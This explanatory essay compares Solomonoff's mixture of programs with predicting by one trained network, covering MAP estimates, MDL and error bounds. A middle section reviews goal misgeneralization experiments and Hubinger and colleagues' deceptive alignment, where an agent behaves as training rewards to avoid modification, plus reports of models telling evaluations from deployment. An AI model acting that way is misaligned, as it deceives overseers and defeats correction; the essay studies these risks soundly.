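# Solomonoff's mixture of programs and the single trained network

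## Predicting with many hypotheses or with one

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It averages the forecasts of every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, giving short programs more weight than long ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, so theorists use it mainly as a standard for comparing practical methods. By contrast, training a neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models, produces a single setting of its internal numbers, which the network then uses for every prediction.

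The difference between predicting with many hypotheses and predicting with one matters for AI safety because some researchers reason about trained networks much as Solomonoff reasoned about programs, by asking which candidate is simplest and therefore most probable. The terms come from Bayesian statistics, and a simple example is enough to illustrate them.

### Three rules for one sequence

Suppose someone watches a machine print 1, 1, 1 and has to predict the fourth symbol. The rule "always print 1" fits these symbols and predicts another 1. The rules "print three 1s and a 0, then start over" and "print three 1s, then 0 forever" fit equally well but predict 0. Each of these rules is a hypothesis, meaning a program or network that assigns probabilities to the next observation given the past ones. These three put all their probability on one symbol, but a hypothesis can also divide it between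 symbols. For example, "every symbol is a fair coin flip" gives each symbol a probability of one half, whatever came before.

Before the machine prints anything, the observer gives each hypothesis a share of belief, called its prior weight. Suppose "always 1" starts with 20 percent, the other two rules have 15 percent each, and the remaining half is spread over rules such as "alternate 1 and 0". These numbers are invented. In Solomonoff induction, a program's length sets its prior weight, and each extra bit roughly halves it. After the machine prints three 1s, every rule that predicted something else drops to zero. Scaling up the remaining weights so that they total 100 percent gives 40, 30 and 30 percent. These updated weights are called the posterior. A coin-flip hypothesis would also have survived, but it would have lost weight relative to the other survivors, because a fair coin gives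 three 1s in a row only one time in eight.

Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Bayesian Learning* (1997) uses the same 40-30-30 split to show that the posterior does not settle how to predict. The observer can average the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each by its posterior probability. This average, the mixture, gives 0 a probability of 60 percent here, because the two rules that predict 0 have a combined posterior probability of 60 percent. None of the three rules makes that prediction, and Mitchell points out that the averaged predictions can differ from those of every hypothesis on the original list.

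Another option is to keep only the hypothesis with the most weight, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In the example, that hypothesis is "always 1", so the observer now predicts 1 with certainty, even though the observer's posterior gives 0 a probability of 60 percent.

The observer can also predict with a posterior sample, which is one hypothesis drawn at random with chances equal to the posterior weights. Mitchell calls this method the Gibbs algorithm and presents it as a substitute for the full average that needs less computation but is less accurate. Over many fresh draws, about 60 percent of the forecasts would be 0, as in the mixture. An observer who draws once and keeps the result has one rule, which may be any of the three. A MAP estimate and a posterior sample are both point hypotheses, meaning that one hypothesis makes all the predictions.

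The most probable hypothesis can be a poor guide to action. In an example from Mitchell, 0.8 percent of a population have a certain cancer. The test for it correctly flags 98 percent of people with the cancer and correctly clears 97 percent of people without it. A patient who tests positive has a 21 percent chance of cancer, so the MAP estimate is "no cancer". A doctor who kept only that estimate would send the patient home, even though a one-in-five chance of cancer is plainly a reason for another test.

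*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the choice between one explanation and many back to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every theory consistent with the observations, and to William of Ockham, whose razor keeps only the simplest. Both rules cause trouble when followed strictly. A watch that shows one o'clock fits the theory that it is one o'clock, and it equally fits the theory that it is three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow. A strict follower of Epicurus could learn nothing from the watch, and a strict follower of Ockham would never consider that it might be slow. Solomonoff's mixture keeps all the theories but gives the simple ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter add that an observer who wants to predict well does not have to find out which hypothesis is true.

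If the machine's fourth symbol is 0, "always 1" is ruled out and the other two rules each have a probability of 50 percent. They also predict different fifth symbols. An observer who kept the list of rules can continue with both, and one who relied on the MAP estimate can choose again as long as they didn't discard the list.

### What training produces

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. These are different from the weights in Solomonoff's mixture, which are shares of belief. In a language model, the function takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text, so one complete setting of the network's weights is a hypothesis in the sense above.

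Training usually starts from random weights. At each step the training software runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are far from the desired ones. It then works out which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in those directions. This is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent when each step uses only a small random batch of the data. After many steps the loss is low and the developers stop. In reinforcement learning the network chooses actions, and the software adjusts the weights, also in small repeated steps, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

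Training keeps one current set of weights, and each step replaces it with a slightly different one. It does not keep a list of rival networks with a probability for each. When training ends, the developers usually freeze the weights and release the system, and every user gets the same weights until the next release.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well while solving the problem in different ways, just as different rules can fit the sequence 1, 1, 1. The resulting networks can then behave differently on inputs unlike those in training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also caution that the weights gradient descent finds are not necessarily the most probable ones under the posterior, so a trained network is not necessarily a MAP estimate. Nor is a single network necessarily overconfident,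 since it can spread its probability over several outcomes, as the coin-flip rule does.

### Several goals that fit the same training

For a system that acts, the ambiguity extends to its goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

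"Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either one. When the researchers placed the coin at a random position in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. Even the agent trained without such levels missed the coin less often than it would have if it had ignored the coin, so "go to the right" only approximately describes what it learned.

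In another of their experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. The training data supported colour and shape equally well as readings of the task, so the preference for colour came from something in the network or the training procedure.

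The consequences can be worse than a loss of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting a set of spheres in the right order. It learned to do this alongside an "expert" that already knew the order, and the feedback was correct throughout training. When the researchers paired it with an "anti-expert", which visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the anti-expert and accumulated negative reward, although standing still would usually have earned about zero.

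Even a full list of what an agent earned reward for may not be enough to predict its later behaviour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which agents learned two goals one after the other. The order affected the agents' later behaviour when the goals shared a feature, such as a colour or a shape.

These agents are small and play simple games, and a few altered levels were enough to expose the difference. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, worry about systems that are released before anyone has run a test that would expose such a difference.

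*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this worry. It considers networks that search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an internal objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making that internal objective match the training objective, and outer alignment is the separate problem of making the training objective match what the designers intend.

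Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical failure of inner alignment. The network's objective differs from the one that training rewards, but the network has a model of the training objective and acts on it for now to avoid being altered by training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a small grid that runs for five episodes, the first two of which are training. Training rewards reaching corner A, while the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, its objective stays the same, and it can reach B in the remaining three episodes, when its weights are frozen.

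The example works only because the agent has an objective that spans episodes, knows what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end. Part of this is no longer hypothetical. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a February 2026 press release, reports that some models can tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. This is evidence of an ability that deceptive alignment would need, but not of a hidden objective.

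### Goals as programs

A goal-program is a hypothesis that describes a trained system as a program pursuing a specified goal. "This network is a program for getting coins" is one, and "this network is a program for going right" is another. The observations are now the network's own behaviour, and several goal-programs can fit them, just as several rules fit the sequence 1, 1, 1.

Langosco and colleagues formalize this kind of inference. They compare how probable an agent's movements are under a mixture over possible reward functions and under a mixture over policies that have no goal. If the mixture over reward functions gives the movements more probability on average, the agent counts as goal-directed, and the same calculation then gives a posterior over its possible goals. The comparison with goalless policies is needed because one can attach a goal to anything. Hubinger and colleagues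 give the example of a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the aim of behaving like a bottle cap. Even a system that does have a goal may not store it in one place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) counts both explicitly learned reward models and implicit representations that play a similar role as goals.

When several goal-programs fit, people naturally ask which is the most probable, and they begin to talk in terms of program priors. Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered measuring how easily training reaches an objective by the objective's length in bits. In his later talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considers what kind of system training favours under two pictures of how training works. In one, separate training runs can end in very different networks; in the other, they end in much the same place, and general biases, such as one towards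 simplicity, decide the outcome. A score that favours goals with short descriptions looks a lot like Solomonoff's prior weight.

In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang notes that an untrained network is a set of random numbers in a fixed architecture, much as a program in Solomonoff's theory is a string of random bits run by a fixed machine. The analogy could be quite close if gradient descent acts like Bayesian updating. Lang does not settle whether it does, and he describes his answers on the subject as very preliminary.

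The best-known theorem about Solomonoff's prior bounds the total prediction error of a mixture in which every program contributes in proportion to its weight. An argument about the most probable goal-program, however, concerns one network and one description of it. It is unclear how much of the theorem's guarantee holds when a single hypothesis makes all the predictions, and whether an argument that ranks goals by simplicity needs that guarantee.

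## How Solomonoff induction predicts and why its total error is bounded

A formula for the mixture makes the theorem easier to follow. Let x be the observations so far and ν (nu) a hypothesis. Write ν(x) for the probability that the hypothesis gives to exactly these observations, and w(ν) for its prior weight. The mixture, usually written ξ (xi), gives x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. To get the probability that the next symbol is a, divide two such sums:

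ξ(a | x) = ξ(xa) / ξ(x)

Here xa means x followed by a. For the machine that printed 1, 1, 1, the three surviving rules had prior weights of 20, 15 and 15 percent, so ξ(111) is 0.5. The two 15 percent rules continue with a 0, so ξ(1110) is 0.3. The ratio is 0.6, the same as the posterior average. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out both forms, and they always agree. The ratio needs no separate updating step, because a hypothesis that gave the past a low probability adds little to either sum.

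This holds for any list of weighted hypotheses. Solomonoff's list contains every hypothesis that a program can compute. In the version most theorists now use, the prior weight of ν is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. The weights add up to at most 1 because no valid program is the beginning of another. Some programs stop printing but run forever, so the theory admits hypotheses whose probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1.

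### Random bits in a universal machine

Rathmanner and Hutter describe a second way to arrive at the same predictor. A universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, is given coin flips as its input. Nearly all such inputs are junk, but some are working programs. A particular 20-bit program turns up with a chance of one in 2^20, or about one in a million, and each further bit halves the chance. Adding up these chances over all programs whose output begins with x gives M(x), the probability of such an output. Rathmanner and Hutter report that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor. The preference for short programs follows from the coin flips and doesn't have to be added separately.

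The mixture also covers random processes, even though the machine is deterministic. For example, one short program copies the rest of its input to the output. Because the input is a string of coin flips, the output is too, so this program represents the hypothesis that every symbol is a fair coin flip.

Many different programs can compute the same hypothesis. One may contain an instruction that has no effect, and another may carry out two steps in the opposite order. In the coin-flip picture, their probabilities add up, so 1,024 such programs of 30 bits each contribute as much as a single program of 20 bits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes explicit that when a hypothesis appears several times in a list, its weight is the sum of the weights of all its entries.

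A hypothesis can therefore be probable because it has a short program or because it has many longer ones. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang points out that having many long programs does not guarantee having a short one. He builds a prior from the chance that random bits will specify a hypothesis, and finds that it differs from the prior based on K, although both lead to the same mixture up to a constant factor.

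A small example in the discussion below Lang's post shows how this can happen. Suppose hypothesis C is an even blend of hypotheses A and B. An observer who gives each of the three a weight of one third makes the same predictions as one who gives A and B one half each and leaves out C. Dividing the weight differently among overlapping hypotheses can therefore change their ranking by probability without changing the mixture.

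### The proof

The sum that defines ξ(x) has no negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. Let μ (mu) be the true distribution, meaning the hypothesis that really generates the observations. Then for every x, however long,

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x)

Theorists call this property dominance.

The effect of dominance is easiest to see when the true rule is deterministic. Suppose the machine prints 1 forever. The rule "always 1" has a prior weight of 20 percent, so the mixture can never give a run of 1s a probability below 20 percent. That probability is the product of the mixture's forecasts for each symbol. The first three forecasts multiply to 0.5, the fourth is 0.4, and after that only "always 1" is left and every forecast is 1. The product is 0.2, exactly the prior weight. Because the product cannot fall below the prior weight, the number of bad forecasts is limited. If a rule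 has a prior weight of 2 to the −K, the mixture can give the correct symbol a probability of one half no more than K times.

When the true distribution is itself random, even a perfect forecaster gives the next symbol a probability below 1. The proof therefore compares the mixture with μ. Dividing both sides of the dominance inequality and taking natural logarithms gives

ln( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ ln( 1 / w(μ) )

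Both μ(x) and ξ(x) are products of one-step probabilities, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term for each step. When we average over the sequences that μ generates, each term becomes the relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, between the true probabilities for the next symbol and the predicted ones. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The relative entropies therefore sum to at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is.

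The last step replaces relative entropy with squared error, which is easier to interpret. For each possible next symbol, take the difference between the true and the predicted probability, square it, and add up the results. If a coin is fair and the forecast for heads is 90 percent, the squared error is 0.16 for heads plus 0.16 for tails, or 0.32. The relative entropy is about 0.51. Squared error is never the larger of the two, so it obeys the same limit:

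total expected squared error ≤ ln( 1 / w(μ) ) = K(μ) · ln 2

Solomonoff published this theorem in 1978. Three decades later, his *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* restated it with a limit half as large, because it counted only the error in the probability of a 1. The version with the larger limit also counts the error in the probability of a 0, which is the same size when there are only two symbols.

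Poland and Hutter (2005) also show, in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, that the expected number of steps at which the mixture's predicted probability is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². The table gives the values for a simple source and a more complex one. A thousand bits is 125 characters of text, about one long sentence.

| Shortest program for the true distribution | Prior weight | Limit on total squared error | Limit on expected steps off by more than 0.1 |
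|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 6.9 | 693 |
| 1,000 bits | about 1 in 10^301 | 693 | about 69,300 |

The prior weight differs by a factor of about 10^298, but the limit on the error differs only by a factor of 100 because it depends on the logarithm of the weight. This makes the theorem useful, since the mixture will learn to predict as well as a hypothesis even if that hypothesis starts with almost no weight.

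The theorem also bears on how many wrong predictions the mixture makes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that the mixture makes only finitely many errors on a computable sequence with no randomness. In a noisy environment, even a forecaster who knows μ keeps making errors, and the number of extra errors the mixture makes grows only like the square root of that forecaster's count. If μ has a 10-bit program and the forecaster's expected number of errors is 10,000, a related bound from Rathmanner and Hutter implies that the mixture's expected number is less than 800 higher.

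### What the average contributes

Most of the proof would work for other predictors. The logarithm of a product is a sum for any predictor, and squared error is at most relative entropy for any pair of distributions. Only dominance depends on the average, and it holds because the sum always includes the term w(μ) · μ(x).

The proof still works if μ ranks far down the posterior for a long time. Wrong hypotheses don't invalidate the inequality, because their terms can only make ξ(x) larger. Giving them prior weight leaves less for μ, which raises the error bound, but the ln(1/w) term already includes this effect.

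If the observer had kept only "always 1" and the next symbol were a 0, the ratio of μ(x) to the observer's probability for x would be infinite, and the proof would fail. Poland and Hutter prove exponentially weaker bounds for an observer who uses one hypothesis at a time but may change it after each symbol.

The argument works for any countable list of weighted hypotheses that includes μ, not just programs. A bound of the same kind exists for averages over the weight settings of a neural network.

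### What the theorem assumes

**Realizability** is the assumption that the true distribution is on the list. Poland and Hutter call it essential in general, although the predictions remain good if some hypothesis on the list is close enough to the truth. Solomonoff's list is so long that the assumption excludes only sources that no program can describe, but Sterkenburg still counts it as a substantive assumption about the world. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature isn't subject to the same limits on computation as statisticians are.

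A weaker guarantee holds without realizability. A forecaster's log loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came up. Sterkenburg shows that, on every sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's weight. The proof again uses dominance. But if every hypothesis predicts the sequence badly, this only ensures that the mixture does not do much worse than the best of them.

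The assumption also matters when only part of the data is predictable. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) consider sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the others can be anything. The error on the repeated bits still goes to zero, but the general bound on its total is exponential in the length of the program for the pattern, whereas the bound in Solomonoff's theorem is proportional to K. They obtain a polynomial bound for patterns that a program can compute within a fixed time limit and that determine each predictable bit from the bits before it.

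**The programming language is a reasonable one.** K is the length of a program in some language, and the theorem doesn't specify the language. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that a poor choice of universal machine can make the limit on total error arbitrarily large. Solomonoff saw the choice as an opportunity, because a researcher who already knows something about the subject can build useful concepts into the machine as short commands. This shortens the program for the true distribution and so lowers the limit.

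**The predictor updates after every observation.** Each forecast in the sum uses all the symbols before it. After a mistake, the correct symbol shifts the mixture's weights, which is why the mistakes eventually stop. If updating stops after step 1,000, the theorem gives no guarantee from step 1,001 onwards.

A single observation can greatly lower the bound on future error. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the example of a sequence in which every symbol is the same complicated picture, 512 by 512 pixels in full colour. The picture may take about 6.3 million bits to describe, so Solomonoff's theorem allows a total error of about 4.4 million. That bound is far too loose, since anyone who has seen the picture a few times expects to see it again. Chernov and colleagues therefore bound the future error by the complexity of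 μ given the observations so far, plus a term that depends on the number of observations. After one picture, a short program that repeats it can produce the rest of the sequence, so the bound on future error falls to a small constant.

Nobody can compute the mixture. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method learns every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence that it never learns. At each step, we compute the predictor's forecast and write down a symbol to which it gave a probability of at most one half. A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. Every trained network is a computable predictor, so such a sequence exists for each one, though it may be very contrived.

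A computer can approximate the mixture from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't compute how far the approximation is from the true value. Solomonoff suggested collecting the set of hypotheses with the largest total weight that one can find in the time available. He added that one can never know whether a given hypothesis has the largest weight of all. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes an efficient version of Solomonoff's method that depends on an unproven assumption that estimating a time-limited form of Kolmogorov complexity is feasible.

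How much an approximation weakens the error bound depends on the source of the data. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors whose average loss, on sequences drawn from the mixture, is at most η bits worse than the mixture's own. The extra squared error is of order η when averaged over all sources in proportion to their prior weight, but it can be of order η/w for a single source of weight w. If η is a hundredth of a bit, the limit on the total error rises from 6.9 to about 22 for a source with a 10-bit program. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, it rises to around 10^299, which is too large to be useful in practice.

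The construction behind this result takes an opening stretch of symbols with a one-in-a-million chance under the mixture and replaces the predictor's next 10,000 forecasts after it with coin flips. Because the opening almost never comes up, this adds at most a hundredth of a bit to the average loss. But if a source always begins this way, the predictor makes all 10,000 coin-flip forecasts on it. A low average loss therefore does not protect rare sources, unlike dominance, which protects rare and common sources alike. Li and Teng prove that losses like those in this example are possible for infinitely many sources, so a better proof could not remove the problem.

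### New situations

Unlike most guarantees in machine learning, Solomonoff's theorem does not require the data to be independent and identically distributed. Under that assumption, every example comes from the same source and is unaffected by the others, and the guarantee does not cover examples from a different source. Solomonoff's theorem allows each symbol to depend on the whole past and the rules to change halfway. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a great advantage, since real experience is clearly not a series of independent draws from one source.

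This theorem appeals to people who think about AI systems in situations unlike their training, because they want to know what a learner does when the world changes, and the theorem still holds when that happens.

The theorem covers such a change by counting it as part of the source. Solomonoff's example is a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are small, then suddenly gets questions about linguistics and starts making errors again. The source that produces correct answers in both subjects has a longer description than the source for algebra alone, so K is larger and the limit is higher. If algebra takes 1,000 bits and both subjects together take 5,000 (invented numbers), the limit rises from 693 to about 3,466. The theorem allows most of that error to occur after the questions change. Someone who has seen only the algebra phase can't know that the larger limit applies.

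So the theorem covers new situations in that the total error across them stays finite, but the predictor may still handle any one of them badly. To handle a new situation well, it needs something about that situation to be predictable from the old. The complexity term in Chernov and colleagues' bound measures this.

### When the errors come

The bound on total error doesn't determine when the errors occur. Chernov and colleagues argue that Solomonoff's mixture is too general for useful statements about its accuracy at any particular step. For simple independent data, by contrast, one can usually say how accurate a forecaster will be after n examples.

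A finite total error doesn't imply that the errors on individual bits shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Solomonoff wrote that it does, but Poland and Hutter explain that the errors need not shrink steadily. For example, a predictor could be perfect except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with an error of 1/k² at the k-th of these steps. Its total error is below 2, yet at step 1,048,576 its error is 1/400, which is more than 2,000 times as large as 1/n. On a computable sequence without randomness, however, the probability of a wrong symbol is below 1/n at all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

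After a long run of 1s, the probability that the mixture gives to a 0 rises and falls as the run grows. It is roughly 2 to the minus K(n), where n is the number of 1s so far and K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. Both probabilities are tiny, but a 0 is more likely after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because "a million 1s and then a 0" is a simpler rule.

For safety, the size of a single error matters more. The squared error at one step can't exceed 2, so one completely wrong forecast fits within the limit of 6.9 for a 10-bit source. Suppose a machine runs safely for a thousand steps and then fails, and a 10-bit program describes this behaviour. A forecaster who gives the failure a 1 percent chance when it happens has a squared error of 1.96 at that step. Dominance also permits this forecast, because it requires the probabilities forecast for the true sequence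 to multiply to at least 1 in 1,024, and this one lowers the product by a factor of 100.

The sum also doesn't measure how much harm each error does. Rathmanner and Hutter give a version for losses, on a scale where the worst outcome at any step counts as 1. If someone who knew the true distribution would lose nothing, the mixture's expected total loss is at most 2 ln(1/w), or about 13.9 for a 10-bit source. This is a good guarantee if the worst outcome is a lost bet, because the losses stop and betting can continue. But the same limit allows more than a dozen worst outcomes even when nobody could undo one of them.

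## What is lost when a single hypothesis does the predicting

Poland and Hutter showed that predictions still converge to the true probabilities when the observer uses only the most probable hypothesis and chooses again after every symbol. But the limit on the total error increases from ln(1/w) for Solomonoff's mixture to a multiple of 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true distribution. For a source with a 10-bit program, the limit rises from about 7 to more than a thousand.

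The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data. The description has two parts. The first specifies the hypothesis ν and takes log₂(1/w(ν)) bits, and the second specifies the data x given ν and takes log₂(1/ν(x)) bits. Suppose a sequence contains 900 ones and 100 zeros in no particular order. The data take 1,000 bits if the hypothesis is a fair coin, and about 469 bits if it is a coin that shows 1 with a probability of 90 percent. MDL therefore selects the biased coin even if specifying that hypothesis takes a few dozen more bits.

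Minimizing the sum of the two lengths is the same as maximizing the product w(ν) · ν(x), so this version of MDL always selects the MAP estimate. Poland and Hutter note that some researchers reserve the name MDL for methods with a particular prior or a more efficient code.

### Static and dynamic MDL

There are two main ways to turn this selection into a forecast. Static MDL finds the MAP estimate for the symbols so far and uses its forecast for the next one. Dynamic MDL makes a separate selection for each symbol that might come next. If ρ(x) is the largest value of w(ν) · ν(x) on the list, dynamic MDL gives the symbol a the probability

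ρ(a | x) = ρ(xa) / ρ(x)

This is the mixture's formula with each sum replaced by its largest term.

In the example of the machine that printed 1, 1, 1, "always 1" had a prior weight of 20 percent, and the two rules that predict a 0 had 15 percent each. Static MDL predicts a 1 with certainty. Dynamic MDL compares the best rule for 1111, which scores 0.20, with the best rule for 1110, which scores 0.15. Dividing both by 0.20 gives 1 and 0.75. These add up to more than 1, so the observer normalizes them, or scales them down to total 1, which gives 57 percent for a 1 and 43 percent for a 0. The mixture assigns 60 percent to a 0 because it counts both rules that predict it, while dynamic MDL counts only one and static MDL counts neither.

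The word "static" is a little misleading, because the static MDL predictor in Poland and Hutter's theorems still selects a new hypothesis after every symbol.

In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Poland and Hutter call static MDL omnipresent in machine learning, and their main example is a neural network. They explain that training only to fit the data as closely as possible gives a maximum likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior. Developers often add regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, to stop the network from fitting accidents of the data. The penalty corresponds to the length of the hypothesis, which is the first half of the description. Training then becomes a search for the MAP estimate within one class of networks, and the network it finds makes all the predictions alone.

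This is an idealization because some kinds of regularization have a different theoretical basis. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) adds that the search usually finds only a local maximum. Dynamic MDL is used less often because it needs almost as much computation as the mixture.

### An exponentially weaker guarantee

The table compares the limits on total expected squared error. All three assume realizability.

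| Predictor | Limit on total squared error | 10-bit source | 1,000-bit source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | 6.9 | 693 |
| Dynamic MDL, normalized | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1,031 | about 10^301 |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 21,504 | about 2 × 10^302 |

Because every limit is finite, each predictor converges to the truth with probability 1, making only finitely many errors above any given size. But a limit of 10^301 is useless in practice, and Poland and Hutter acknowledge this problem for large classes of hypotheses.

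The gap also applies to losses. Suppose a predictor that knew the true distribution would lose nothing. For a 10-bit source, which has prior weight w = 2^-10, the mixture's loss is then at most 13.9, while the limit for static MDL on a binary sequence is 42/w, or about 43,000.

The proof for dynamic MDL shows where the extra error comes from. The largest term in the mixture's sum is at least as large as the term for the true distribution μ, so ρ also has the dominance property:

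ρ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x)

If ρ were a proper probability distribution, dynamic MDL would have the same bound as the mixture. But its forecast probabilities can add up to more than 1, and scaling them down lowers the probability of the correct symbol. Poland and Hutter show that the resulting loss is at most 1/w in total. The loss at each step is at most the amount by which the sum of the forecasts exceeds 1. They average this excess over the sequences that μ generates and use dominance again to show that it is at most 1/w times the increase in the sum of ρ over all sequences of a given length when the length grows by one symbol. These increases total at most 1 because ρ(x) is never larger than ξ(x).

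The proof for static MDL first bounds the total difference between its forecasts and those of dynamic MDL. It then combines this bound with the one for dynamic MDL, which produces the factor of 21.

Static MDL also loses the mixture's guarantee on log loss. Poland and Hutter give an example with two equally weighted hypotheses, a fair coin and "always 0", in which the fair coin is the true one. If the first flip is a 0, which happens half the time, the MAP estimate is "always 0". That hypothesis assigns probability zero to a 1 on the next flip, so the expected log loss is infinite. The squared error at that step is only 0.5, which is one reason they state their results for static MDL in terms of squared error.

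The bounds don't require the data to come from an unchanging source. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) extends them to tasks that involve predicting an output, such as a label, from an input, such as a picture. Any mechanism may choose the inputs, as long as the true rule for producing outputs from inputs is on the list. The paper also notes that swapping two hidden units in a layer of a neural network leaves its behaviour unchanged, so no amount of data can identify one true setting of the weights. The bounds still hold because they concern only predictions.

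### A thousand rivals

Dynamic MDL can accumulate an error of order 1/w, as Poland and Hutter show with a list of N deterministic rules. Suppose N = 1,024 and the true rule prints 1 forever. The 1,023 rivals print 1s and then switch permanently to 0s, each at a different step from step 1 to step 1,023. Every rule has a prior weight of 1/1,024.

At step 1, one of the 1,024 rules predicts a 0, so the mixture assigns a probability of 1/1,024 to a 0. A 1 appears and that rule drops out. At step 2, one of the remaining 1,023 rules predicts a 0 and is eliminated in the same way. This continues until step 1,023, when two rules remain and the mixture assigns a probability of one half to each symbol. After that, it assigns a probability of 1 to the correct symbol at every step. Its total squared error is twice the sum of 1/k² for k from 2 to 1,024, or about 1.29. The probabilities it assigned to the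 correct symbols multiply to 1/1,024, so its log loss is ln 1,024, or 6.93.

Dynamic MDL uses only the best rule for each possible next symbol. At each of the first 1,023 steps, the best rule that predicts a 0 has the same weight as the best rule that predicts a 1, even when hundreds of rules predict a 1. Dynamic MDL therefore gives each symbol a 50 percent chance, which adds 0.5 to the squared error at every step, for a total of 511.5.

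Static MDL can do worse if the prior weights very slightly favour rules that switch earlier, with the true rule last. Until only the true rule remains, the MAP estimate is the surviving rule that is about to switch, and it predicts a 0 with certainty. When a 1 appears, that rule is eliminated, and the next rule makes the same mistake one step later. Static MDL therefore makes 1,023 wrong predictions in a row, all with certainty, for a total squared error of 2,046.

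The gap comes from how much weight each mistake eliminates. When all the rules are deterministic, a mistake by static MDL eliminates the rule it was using. That rule had at least as much prior weight as the true one, w, so static MDL can make at most 1/w − 1 mistakes. When the mixture gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, the observation eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. This can happen at most log₂(1/w) times, which is ten for this list.

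An observer who predicts with one hypothesis at a time can make far fewer mistakes by drawing a fresh sample from the posterior before each symbol. In this example, the chance of drawing the rule that is about to switch is 1/1,024 at the first step, 1/1,023 at the second and 1/2 at the last, so the expected number of mistakes is the sum of 1/k for k from 2 to 1,024, or about 6.5. In general, when the true rule is deterministic, fresh sampling makes at most ln(1/w) mistakes on average, because the chance of a mistake at each step is no larger than the mixture's log loss at that step. The exponential gap comes from always choosing the top-ranked hypothesis, which can be wrong at every step while holding only a small part of the posterior.

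### Predictors that stop updating

Now suppose the observer draws one posterior sample after 512 symbols and keeps it. The true rule and 511 rivals then remain, all with the same weight, so the sample is wrong with probability 511/512. A wrong rule may predict correctly for up to 510 more symbols. Then it switches to 0s while the machine keeps printing 1s, and every prediction from then on is wrong.

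Averaging alone would not prevent this. Suppose the observer keeps all 512 surviving rules but stops updating their weights. At step 513, one rule predicts a 0, so the average gives a 0 a probability of 1/512. By step 768, half the rules predict a 0, and the probability is 50 percent. From step 1,023 onwards, it stays at 99.8 percent, because the rules that have already failed keep their full weight.

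| Predictor | Total squared error when the machine prints 1 forever |
|---|---|
| Mixture | 1.29 |
| Fresh posterior sample at each step | 13.0 on average |
| Dynamic MDL | 511.5 |
| Static MDL, with weights tilted towards early switches | 2,046 |
| Average with weights frozen after 512 symbols | no limit |
| One posterior sample frozen after 512 symbols | no limit, with probability 511/512 |

Dropping the average and ceasing to update are therefore separate losses. An observer who keeps updating but predicts with only the MAP estimate can make many mistakes, though only finitely many, while one who stops updating too early may keep making mistakes forever, whether or not they average.

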